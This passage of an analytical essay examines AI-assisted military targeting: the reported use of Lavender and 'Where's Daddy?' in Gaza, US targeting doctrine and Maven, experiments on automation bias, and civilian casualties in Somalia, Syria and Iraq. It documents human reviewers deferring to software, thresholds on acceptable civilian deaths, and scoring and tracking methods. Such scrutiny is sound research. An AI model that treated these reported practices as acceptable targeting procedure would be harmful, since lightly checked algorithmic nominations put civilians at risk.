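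The reply refutes the claim about intention, but it leaves out that the drone crew aims at the man on the list, whereas nobody aims at a bystander killed by a stray shell. The Americans in Kabul also aimed at the wrong man, but they had watched him for hours and believed he was a bomber. An officer who accepts a name without looking into it has no comparable belief about that person. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the protocol was to go ahead even when unsure that the machine was right, because it was known to be right statistically. Another said junior militants weren't worth an investigator's time, and that you accepted the risk of attacking someone by mistake and lived with it.

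The amount of work needed to reduce the errors also matters. A gun crew can do little about the scatter of unguided shells once it has chosen to fire them, but an intelligence service can investigate a name. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 100 analysts 37 days if they worked ten hours a day. An army under attack may decide that it can't wait that long. That decision is harder to defend if the targets pose little immediate danger, or if officers lowered the threshold only because they ran out of names.

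Brehm, who discusses part of this problem under the heading "calculated blindness", argues that people must be involved closely enough in algorithmic targeting to explain the reasoning behind a decision in a specific case. An officer who knows only that nine in ten names on the list are right can't give that explanation for Samir.

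## How does a nomination become an approved strike?

After an officer accepts a name from a list, American doctrine still requires several people to check the target, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and approve the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described these steps in their 2018 targeting manual. The manual can't show how carefully anyone follows it in a war, but it is a published standard that readers can compare with officers' accounts of real campaigns.

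### The steps in American doctrine

Staff first open an electronic folder on the nominated person or place and fill it with intelligence, plans and legal information. When the folder meets a set standard, the nomination becomes a candidate target. The commander can then choose to have the intelligence agencies vet it, which means checking that analysts have understood what the target does for the enemy. The Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets that analysts could easily have misjudged or that may also have civilian uses, because vetting everything would leave the agencies less time for the risky cases. A commander may attack a target despite the agencies' doubts.

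A board or similar body must validate each target. It checks that the target fits the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when it may fire. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. If the force treats all members of the armed group as lawful targets, Samir would probably pass validation, because his folder lists him as a member.

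Somebody must also positively identify the target, which means establishing what it is from its observable characteristics. The manual's methods include looking at the target and analysing its electronic signals. These work well for aircraft and tanks. A drone crew watching Samir's house could confirm that a man had gone inside and that the right phone was there, but the picture would not show whether he belonged to the group.

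Planners choose a weapon by calculating what would produce the desired damage, given the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the weapon falls. For each option, trained staff estimate the harm to civilians. Under a US military instruction, *Damage Estimate Methodology*, the analyst making this estimate is not primarily responsible for positive identification, so the analyst who counts the people around Samir can take it as given that he is a fighter.

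A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. How senior that commander must be depends partly on the expected harm. Each regional command has criteria for sensitive targets, and staff refer attacks that exceed them to the secretary of defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs say nobody should authorise a strike based on a casualty estimate alone. Planners give the joint force commander a ranked list of planned targets to approve, reject or change, so a single decision can cover many of them.

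Shortly before the attack, staff check that the target still matters and that they have the right location. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

### Planned attacks and sudden ones

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the lead time for planning American air attacks at 72 hours. Some planned targets are scheduled for attack at a set time. Others are "on call", meaning staff have prepared the attack but have not yet found the target.

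Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become important too late to be included in the current plan. It usually takes place within a 24-hour period and can take minutes. The Joint Chiefs require the same general rigour but accept that staff may know less about the target before an attack. Staff can also carry out several steps at once. If an aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may be able to find, identify and attack a target with much less outside coordination.

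For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs mainly advise doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. A commander might decide on Monday which kinds of missile launcher justify an immediate attack and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. A crew that finds a launcher on Thursday then only has to recognise that it meets those criteria. A quick strike may involve as many decisions as a slow one, but people make more of them before anyone has seen the target.

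### Decisions about one case and decisions about thousands

Software can apply such advance decisions to a whole population. The table shows all three stages of a strike on a person, combining the American steps with the kind of scoring system reported in Gaza.

| Step | Who or what decides | One case, or fixed beforehand for many? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whose data to collect | Commanders and intelligence chiefs | Fixed beforehand |
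| Define and label "members" | Commanders, analysts and data scientists | Fixed beforehand |
| Score each person | Software | Each case, using the same model |
| Set the threshold | An officer or commander | Fixed beforehand |
| Nominate a target | Software or an analyst | Each case, if the score passes the threshold |
| Validate and identify | Analysts, a review board, operations staff | One case, if they examine the evidence |
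| Set the civilian casualty limit | Senior commanders or political leaders | Fixed beforehand |
| Estimate harm to civilians | An analyst, software or both | Each case, often using a standard model |
| Choose the weapon | Planners | One case, unless a general rule decides it |
| Give legal advice | A military lawyer | One case, or general guidance for many |
| Approve the attack | A commander of the required rank | One case, or a list |
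| Carry out the attack | A crew or unit | One case |
| Assess the result | Analysts | One case, if policy requires it |

Sylvia (2025) argues that a low threshold could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with highly reliable software. A reviewer could not detect this from a single file, and would have to count how many of several hundred files were wrong.

A civilian casualty limit works in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 nominated men live in separate houses, 300 with four civilians each and 700 with ten. A limit of five permits attacks on the first 300 houses, where 1,200 civilians live. Raising the limit to 15 permits attacks on all 1,000 houses, where 8,200 civilians live, even though nobody has learned anything new about any of the men.

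Such limits can protect civilians by forcing officers to seek permission before they risk more lives. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State, said in an interview quoted by +972 Magazine that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, while the limit for one on Osama bin Laden would have been 30. Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command to carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit stops being a safeguard if officers treat every number below it as already approved, because an attack expected to kill 14 people then needs no more thought than one expected to kill nobody.

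### The account of Gaza in late 2023

Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that fixed rules had replaced most decisions about individual cases, at least for suspected junior militants. After the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's list, they said, officers had to check only that such a nominee was male. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name probably meant that the software had made a mistake.

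The officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, often just listening to a voice, and did dozens of these checks a day. "I had zero added value as a human," he said, apart from serving as a stamp of approval. Fifty such checks would take less than 17 minutes. B. presumably had other work, but his caseload doesn't explain why he couldn't spend five minutes on each name. He said officers had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

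Checking that a target is a man catches only the errors in which the listed person is a woman. If 100 names out of 1,000 are wrong and 20 of those belong to women, the check leaves 80 wrong names out of 980, or about 8%. It would miss Samir, or a son or brother using a militant's phone.

The next step was to find the man. The officers said the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home, where they were easier to locate because its records linked almost everyone in Gaza to a house. The officers entered names into tracking programs, including "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when a marked person appeared to enter the family home. The targeting officer then marked the house for bombing.

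In American terms, each man had become something like an on-call target. One source said he had once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

The alert could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. In the Spanish edition of the investigation, +972 Magazine describes a target who seemed to be at home at eight in the evening, and whose house the air force bombed at three in the morning. He had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed an attack on a family's home when the target wasn't there. Officers sometimes checked the location again and sometimes assumed that a man who had been home a few hours earlier was still there.

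### How many civilians could die

Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. They said it authorised killing more than 100 civilians on several occasions to kill a battalion or brigade commander. B. said the limit for junior militants was 15 in the first week, when officers often didn't count the people in a house. The limit then fell to five, which he said made attacks very difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. It later rose again.

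The target's rank also affected the choice of weapon. Three sources said the army saved its expensive bombs by using only unguided ones on junior men. The unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. One source said the army would therefore attack a junior man in a building of a few storeys but not in a high-rise, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor.

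The sources said software estimated how many civilians were in a house by taking the number of people who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had gone, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten. In earlier wars the army had watched houses to check these figures, but it had stopped doing so. NZ Herald also reports that the military used data-mining software to estimate how many civilians a bombing raid might harm.

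The method described by +972's sources would tend to undercount the people in the houses the army attacked, because families usually leave together. If a street has ten houses of ten people each and half the people have fled, five houses may be empty and five may still hold ten people each. The software counts five people in every house, so all ten houses meet a limit of five. An alert that the target is at home suggests that his house is one of the occupied ones, where the true number is ten, or more if relatives have taken shelter there. One source said that officers had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

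In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. The sources said the army dropped this step after strikes on junior militants to save time. Without it, nobody could compare the casualty estimates with the results, or find out whether the 10% error rate from the initial check still held.

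The accounts disagree about how long this lasted. According to the officer E., the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for two weeks at most, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. This is hard to reconcile with the other sources' claim that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. Another officer, A., said the high casualty limit applied for most of the time he served. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure.

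### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own, stricter rules. The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said officers must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually rather than by category. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft computers calculated where to release the unguided ones. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

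The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a longer explanation that June and last updated it in October 2026. It describes three people with separate roles: an intelligence analyst who identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer who approves the identification, and an operational commander who decides whether to strike. An analyst may not rely solely on a suggestion from the Gospel or on a person's presence in Lavender. The IDF argues that the tools reduce errors because they help analysts find relevant and current intelligence, and it calls the claim that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

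However, +972's sources said that people, not an autonomous weapon, approved the attacks, but that they scarcely examined the software's suggestions. The sources were describing practice, while the military's reply is mostly about what its procedures require. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored a rule requiring independent examination. But B. described the short check as the protocol, so one side must be wrong about what the rules for junior targets were. The military has not published the relevant orders or any record of how long reviews took.

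Some later reporting supports the officers. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it still obeyed the law. According to a former senior military official cited in the NZ Herald article, reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or AI. If so, a commander could follow the IDF's three-person procedure and still not know which targets needed closer review.

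Outside analysts have changed their views as reports emerged. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, written before the Lavender reports, judged that software most likely found patterns in intelligence and people created the targets, since commanders would want several people to cross-check a strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* later concluded that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than accuracy, but added that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

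### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

American officers also present speed as the main benefit of a different targeting system, the Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Probasco's earlier study of the corps reports that it had set a goal of making up to 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

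If the same 20 people met that goal, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the staff figure describes a reduction in personnel and the hourly rate is a goal. A decision may also be a rejection. If each target needed three of these people, one to check the identification, one to estimate the harm to civilians and one to give approval, each would have 24 seconds, not much more than B. had.

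In 72 seconds, an officer can read about 300 words, or look at an image and see whether the object in the yellow box is a tank. The officer can check the date of the picture and whether the place is on the no-strike list. That may be enough for a tank in open country, but it isn't enough time to discover that Samir's SIM cards belong to his customers, or that the warehouse is now a clinic, unless someone has already put this in the file. More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, since analysts watched the white Corolla in Kabul for eight hours and still misjudged it.

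Staff can be cut a hundredfold without an equal cut in scrutiny, because some of the old work was copying information, such as coordinates, from one system to another, which made nobody safer. Supporters of the software argue that it leaves people more time for difficult cases, as it could in the following example. Twenty people working for one hour have 20 working hours between them. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions are easy and take 20 seconds each, they take up five of those hours, leaving 15 hours for the 100 hard cases, or nine minutes each.

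That helps only if the team knows which cases are hard. A blurred image or a score just above the threshold is an obvious candidate for a longer look, but Samir's file would probably get the 20 seconds because his SIM cards, evening journeys and calls to a commander all seem to support one another.

Commanders also have to spend the saved time on checking. In remarks reported by The Jerusalem Post, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a policy group, argued that the faster Israel removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote during the 2026 war with Iran that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Neither argument determines how long a person should spend on each decision. The officer called C. said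 that in Gaza, if something prevented one attack, officers simply moved to the next target because another 36,000 were waiting.

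## Do reviewers correct the machine or defer to it?

The officer called B. said that reviewers stopped checking names thoroughly once Lavender seemed right most of the time. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it can lead to two kinds of error. An officer who approves Samir's name because of his score, despite a note in the file about a repair shop, makes an error of commission by following wrong advice. An officer who doesn't ask what a warehouse is used for, because no warning appeared on the screen, makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice despite evidence that the program is more reliable than one's own judgement.

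An officer's aversion to software might spare somebody it nominated, but it can also lead to a wrongful attack when the software advises against one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite problem in two 2003 accidents with Patriot air defence missiles, which killed three people. It attributes them partly to faulty automatic identification and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

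An officer who is following orders is neither correcting the machine nor deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, that excess trust comes from a decision by senior officers, not from the operator's psychology. They also think early reports of Lavender reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If the brief check was the protocol, as B. said, training him to be more sceptical would have made little difference unless his orders also changed.

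### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are more prone to automation bias than other people of their age. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed an online exercise. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university and done the same exercise in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right, and then ten test rounds, in which the pictures were partly obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. After answering in a test round, they usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. They were told whether the adviser was an AI algorithm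 or a human analyst, and whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation 20 times in 516 (3.9%), and the general public did so 143 times in 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misleads people. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

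The paper reports nearly identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks overstated. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number in the comparison. The comparison therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the paper defines following advice as switching, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse, so the real rate could be much lower.

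The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect it comes from military education and training with AI, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't tell two aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. However, the difference in resistance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. How well the adviser had been tested made little difference to the public.

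### Why other experiments disagree

The public group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia and six other countries. Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted a switch whether the advice was right or wrong, so the results show how much people relied on AI, not whether they relied on it too much.

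An experiment with 135 students found much stronger deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed them eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the students had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the students decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 54%.

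In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian military cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The cadets watched short films in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an object detector produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. A small effect could go undetected in a sample of 81, but not one as large as the one in the robot experiment.

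The most likely reason for the difference is that the Australian cadets could look at the object in the stranger's hand, while the students had only a faint memory of a symbol. The students who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer, with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. An officer reviewing Samir's file is more like the students, because membership of an armed group isn't visible in a photograph.

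*Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study, has the largest military sample. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack was likely to cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to software. The result is hard to compare with B.'s account, because he described a routine in which nobody expected him to weigh each case.

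Advice can also affect what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human assistant for three months in a command simulation, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds anyway or tried to give the expected answer. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), another military experiment, found that an AI's behaviour influenced participants' decisions and that they felt less responsible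 when working with it.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these participants had been awake for twenty hours, had a quota to fill or knew that a superior was waiting, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The West Point exercise took a median of 12 minutes and earned cadets a tiny amount of course credit. Many participants in the other studies were students, and even the cadets weren't trained target analysts. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers more senior than the cadets, at American war colleges, but asked about their trust in AI and didn't measure their performance with it.

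Real conditions could also shift the results in either direction. Fatigue probably makes officers more inclined to accept the machine's answer, while fear of killing civilians may make them more cautious, as it seems to have done in the Israeli study.

The aircraft task probably overstates how well people would catch errors in target review, for two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a nomination usually starts with the software's conclusion. The advice was also wrong half the time. A reviewer whose system is right nine times in ten sees long runs of good recommendations and has less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software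 could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its remaining errors.

### When can a reviewer catch a mistake?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Review improves the list only if officers reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than right ones. If c is the share of wrong nominations they reject and r is the share of right ones, then:

odds of error after review = odds of error before review × (1 − c) / (1 − r)

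Suppose software nominates 1,000 people as targets and 100 of the nominations are wrong. If reviewers reject 60% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones, 40 wrong names remain among 895, or 4.5%. Now suppose the reviewers see only a summary written by the software, and the summaries of the wrong cases look just like those of the right ones. If they reject 10% of each, 90 wrong names remain among 900, or 10%. Rejecting more nominations at the same rate for both groups would shorten the list, but 10% of the remaining names would still be wrong.

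Independent evidence matters most because a reviewer can't check the software's advice without it. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their main measure of automation bias because a hidden feature made it impossible for participants to check the advice. An officer with only a summary is always in that position. To catch the mistake about Samir, someone would need evidence from outside the phone records, such as his shop's order book or a report from someone who knows his trade. An explanation of the score would make the nomination more persuasive, but it would only list the habits that raised the score, which the software had already used.

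More time helps if the officer can spend it looking at such evidence, but an officer who has only the summary may learn nothing more by studying it longer. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but these had both shorter time limits and less visible aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene.

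Reviewers also need to know how the system tends to fail. The West Point cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, which suggests that people can use such information. An officer who knows that militants often pass their phones to relatives can ask for a recent recording of the user's voice. Without recordings, the officer knows that some names are probably wrong but can't tell which. The summary's wording can also mislead. Wood and colleagues note that the way a decision-support system frames a choice can undermine careful judgement.

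We learn least from these experiments about one condition, the power to refuse, because participants could ignore the advice without consequences. In a real unit, refusing may mean explaining to a commander who wants more targets why a name with a score of 83 should come off the list. An officer who has read the order book can give a reason, but one who has seen only the summary can say little more than that they feel uneasy, and the commander can answer that the system is usually right.

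Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a common kind of experiment in which participants judge whether factory items are faulty, receive a machine's opinion, and then see the correct answer. They can gradually learn how far to trust the machine and themselves. The students who worked with the robot received no such feedback, and Israeli reviewers would have received none once the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants.

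Without feedback, reviewers may even learn the software's errors from experience. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. A reviewer who has approved thousands of summaries may therefore have learned to identify militants by the software's criteria, and would find Samir's file convincing because it meets them.

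### Should people defer to a tested system?

A reviewer who correctly identifies a man as a fighter must still decide whether to kill him. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can bring practical judgement to this decision, an ability that software lacks. They say that it can't be reduced to rules. If it could, developers would probably have programmed it already. They discuss the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun when someone takes aim at him. He is a lawful target, but a person who sees him like this may decide not to shoot. They argue that nobody could train a system on every detail that might matter in this way, whereas people can notice such a detail without looking for it.

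That last step is weak because machine learning doesn't require anyone to write down a rule. A model could learn from examples to imitate soldiers' hesitation. But armies would first have to record the occasions when soldiers chose not to shoot, and the model might still miss a reason for mercy that the examples didn't include.

One argument for deferring to the machine is that people judge badly under pressure, even when they are trained professionals. The crew of the Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner in 1988, and analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber in Kabul in 2021. People who rely on intuition can also condemn someone whose behaviour merely looks odd. The optimists whom Dobos and colleagues describe expect AI to reduce such mistakes by helping soldiers make better decisions quickly. Developers can test a system on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, and it doesn't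 get tired or angry.

Wood and Rebera accept part of this. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, overload and emotional stress can exhaust. Taking a nap, they add, is sometimes the sound military decision. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might reasonably let software intercept incoming missiles and drones, to save her judgement for harder questions. Dobos and colleagues discuss a risk of handing over too much, "moral deskilling", which is the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to make ethical decisions through lack of practice. Soldiers who had lost that ability would be least prepared when the software failed or gave no guidance.

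The argument for deferring to the software is strongest where testers can check its answers. They can check whether it identifies airliners correctly, so a good test record is a reason to trust it over a frightened crew. A low error rate in identifying soldiers is no reason to defer to it on whether to spare one who is bathing, because testers have no correct answer to check that decision against. Whether Samir belongs to the group is a question of fact, but an army that rarely learns the truth about the people on its list can't claim to have tested its software on that question.

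An army could also attack only if a person approves and the software gives no warning that the target may be civilian. By Kahn and colleagues' account, that rule would have saved the airliner. It would also allow a person to spare the bathing soldier, but it would let some real threats escape.

Practical judgement would help Samir less, because it depends on noticing something, and the reviewer sees only a file on a man the software has marked as a fighter. The drone crew might see him carrying a customer's broken phone or playing with a child, but by then several people will have approved the strike, and the crew will have good reason to think he is a fighter.

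## What has happened to civilians where these systems were used?

Supporters of algorithmic targeting say it protects civilians by helping forces identify targets more accurately and so attack fewer of the wrong people. The Israeli military argues this about its own tools. Critics say it endangers civilians because finding targets faster will lead forces to attack more of them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that automated weapons might prove safer overall, but that automation could also "make deadly errors at scale".

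The two claims can both be true, because they concern different numbers. Take an invented air force that adopts targeting software between one year and the next:

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 300 |
| Valid targets hit | 80 | 150 |
| Civilians killed | 40 | 90 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Civilians killed per valid target | 0.50 | 0.60 |

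Supporters could cite the fall in civilian deaths per strike, which was about a quarter, while critics could cite total civilian deaths, which more than doubled. Deaths per strike fell partly because many of the extra strikes hit empty buildings, killing nobody and achieving nothing. Civilian deaths per valid target, a measure that removes this effect, rose. If the air force had hit the same 150 valid targets in the old way, about 75 civilians would have died instead of 90.

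The number of deaths per valid target is the closest measure of how well a force identifies what it attacks, but it is the hardest to calculate because someone has to establish which targets were valid. The total number of deaths matters most to people living under the bombing.

### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book, US special forces received Project Maven's detection software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives a rough comparison of the two years before and after that date, using records from Airwars, which collects local reports of civilian harm.

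Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the period before Maven and 153 in the period after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. About one in seven strikes reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

The number of strikes explains most of the rise. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are explained by the extra strikes and 19 by a higher toll per strike. The increase from one in seven strikes to one in five is weak evidence that strikes became more dangerous. Those shares represent only about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and about 31 of the 153 later ones, so the difference between the shares could easily have arisen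 by chance.

The rules had also changed nine months before the software arrived. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time, said that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically. The military's Africa Command told The Intercept (2019) that Bolduc had summarised the standards inaccurately, but declined to say what they were.

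The timing suggests that policy was responsible for much of the increase. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) dates a dramatic rise in reported strikes to the March directive. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven reached Somalia only in the last weeks of that first year. Amnesty also blamed the broader mandate for conditions that led to the deaths of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, before Maven arrived. The men had gone to irrigate farmland, and one was a father of 13.

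Later strike counts in Somalia varied more with who was president than with the growth of targeting software. Common Dreams cites a tally of 63 strikes in 2019 under Trump, 51 during Joe Biden's four years in office, and 96 in part of 2025, after Trump had returned. Strikes were less frequent under Biden even though the Maven programme grew throughout his term.

Shabibi's earlier period therefore includes about nine months of the looser rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would keep the known rules more consistent, but would leave even fewer strikes to compare. Strikes in the later period did not necessarily involve Maven, because the special forces in Somalia disconnected the early software for a time. A Pentagon inquiry published by The Intercept (2023) acknowledged that a 2018 strike killed a woman and a child. That strike counts in the later period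 whether or not any software contributed to it.

The death counts are also uncertain. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for almost nineteen years. The Airwars minimum counts only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair, so either the four-year comparison includes weaker reports or Airwars has revised its data. US forces had confirmed five deaths in the whole campaign.

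Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. Maven could have improved identification, with the looser rules masking the effect. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

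### A vehicle near Barisha

Individual cases can show how software contributed to a death, but not how often this happens. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from their day's work at an olive press. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that Maven detected the men's vehicle after the people on watch had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack.

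Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat, who was 35 and had five children, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected the vehicle. If the three men were civilians, the mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile, and better detection made that mistake possible. "Better identification" can mean detecting more objects or knowing more about each one, and Maven did the first at Barisha. A force that detects every car near a raid, without learning more about who is inside, may kill more civilians than one that misses some cars.

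### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away, according to his family, and his brother identified his remains.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. She told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". In remarks quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, she said the military had also had "more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days". She did not claim in these remarks that fewer civilians had died.

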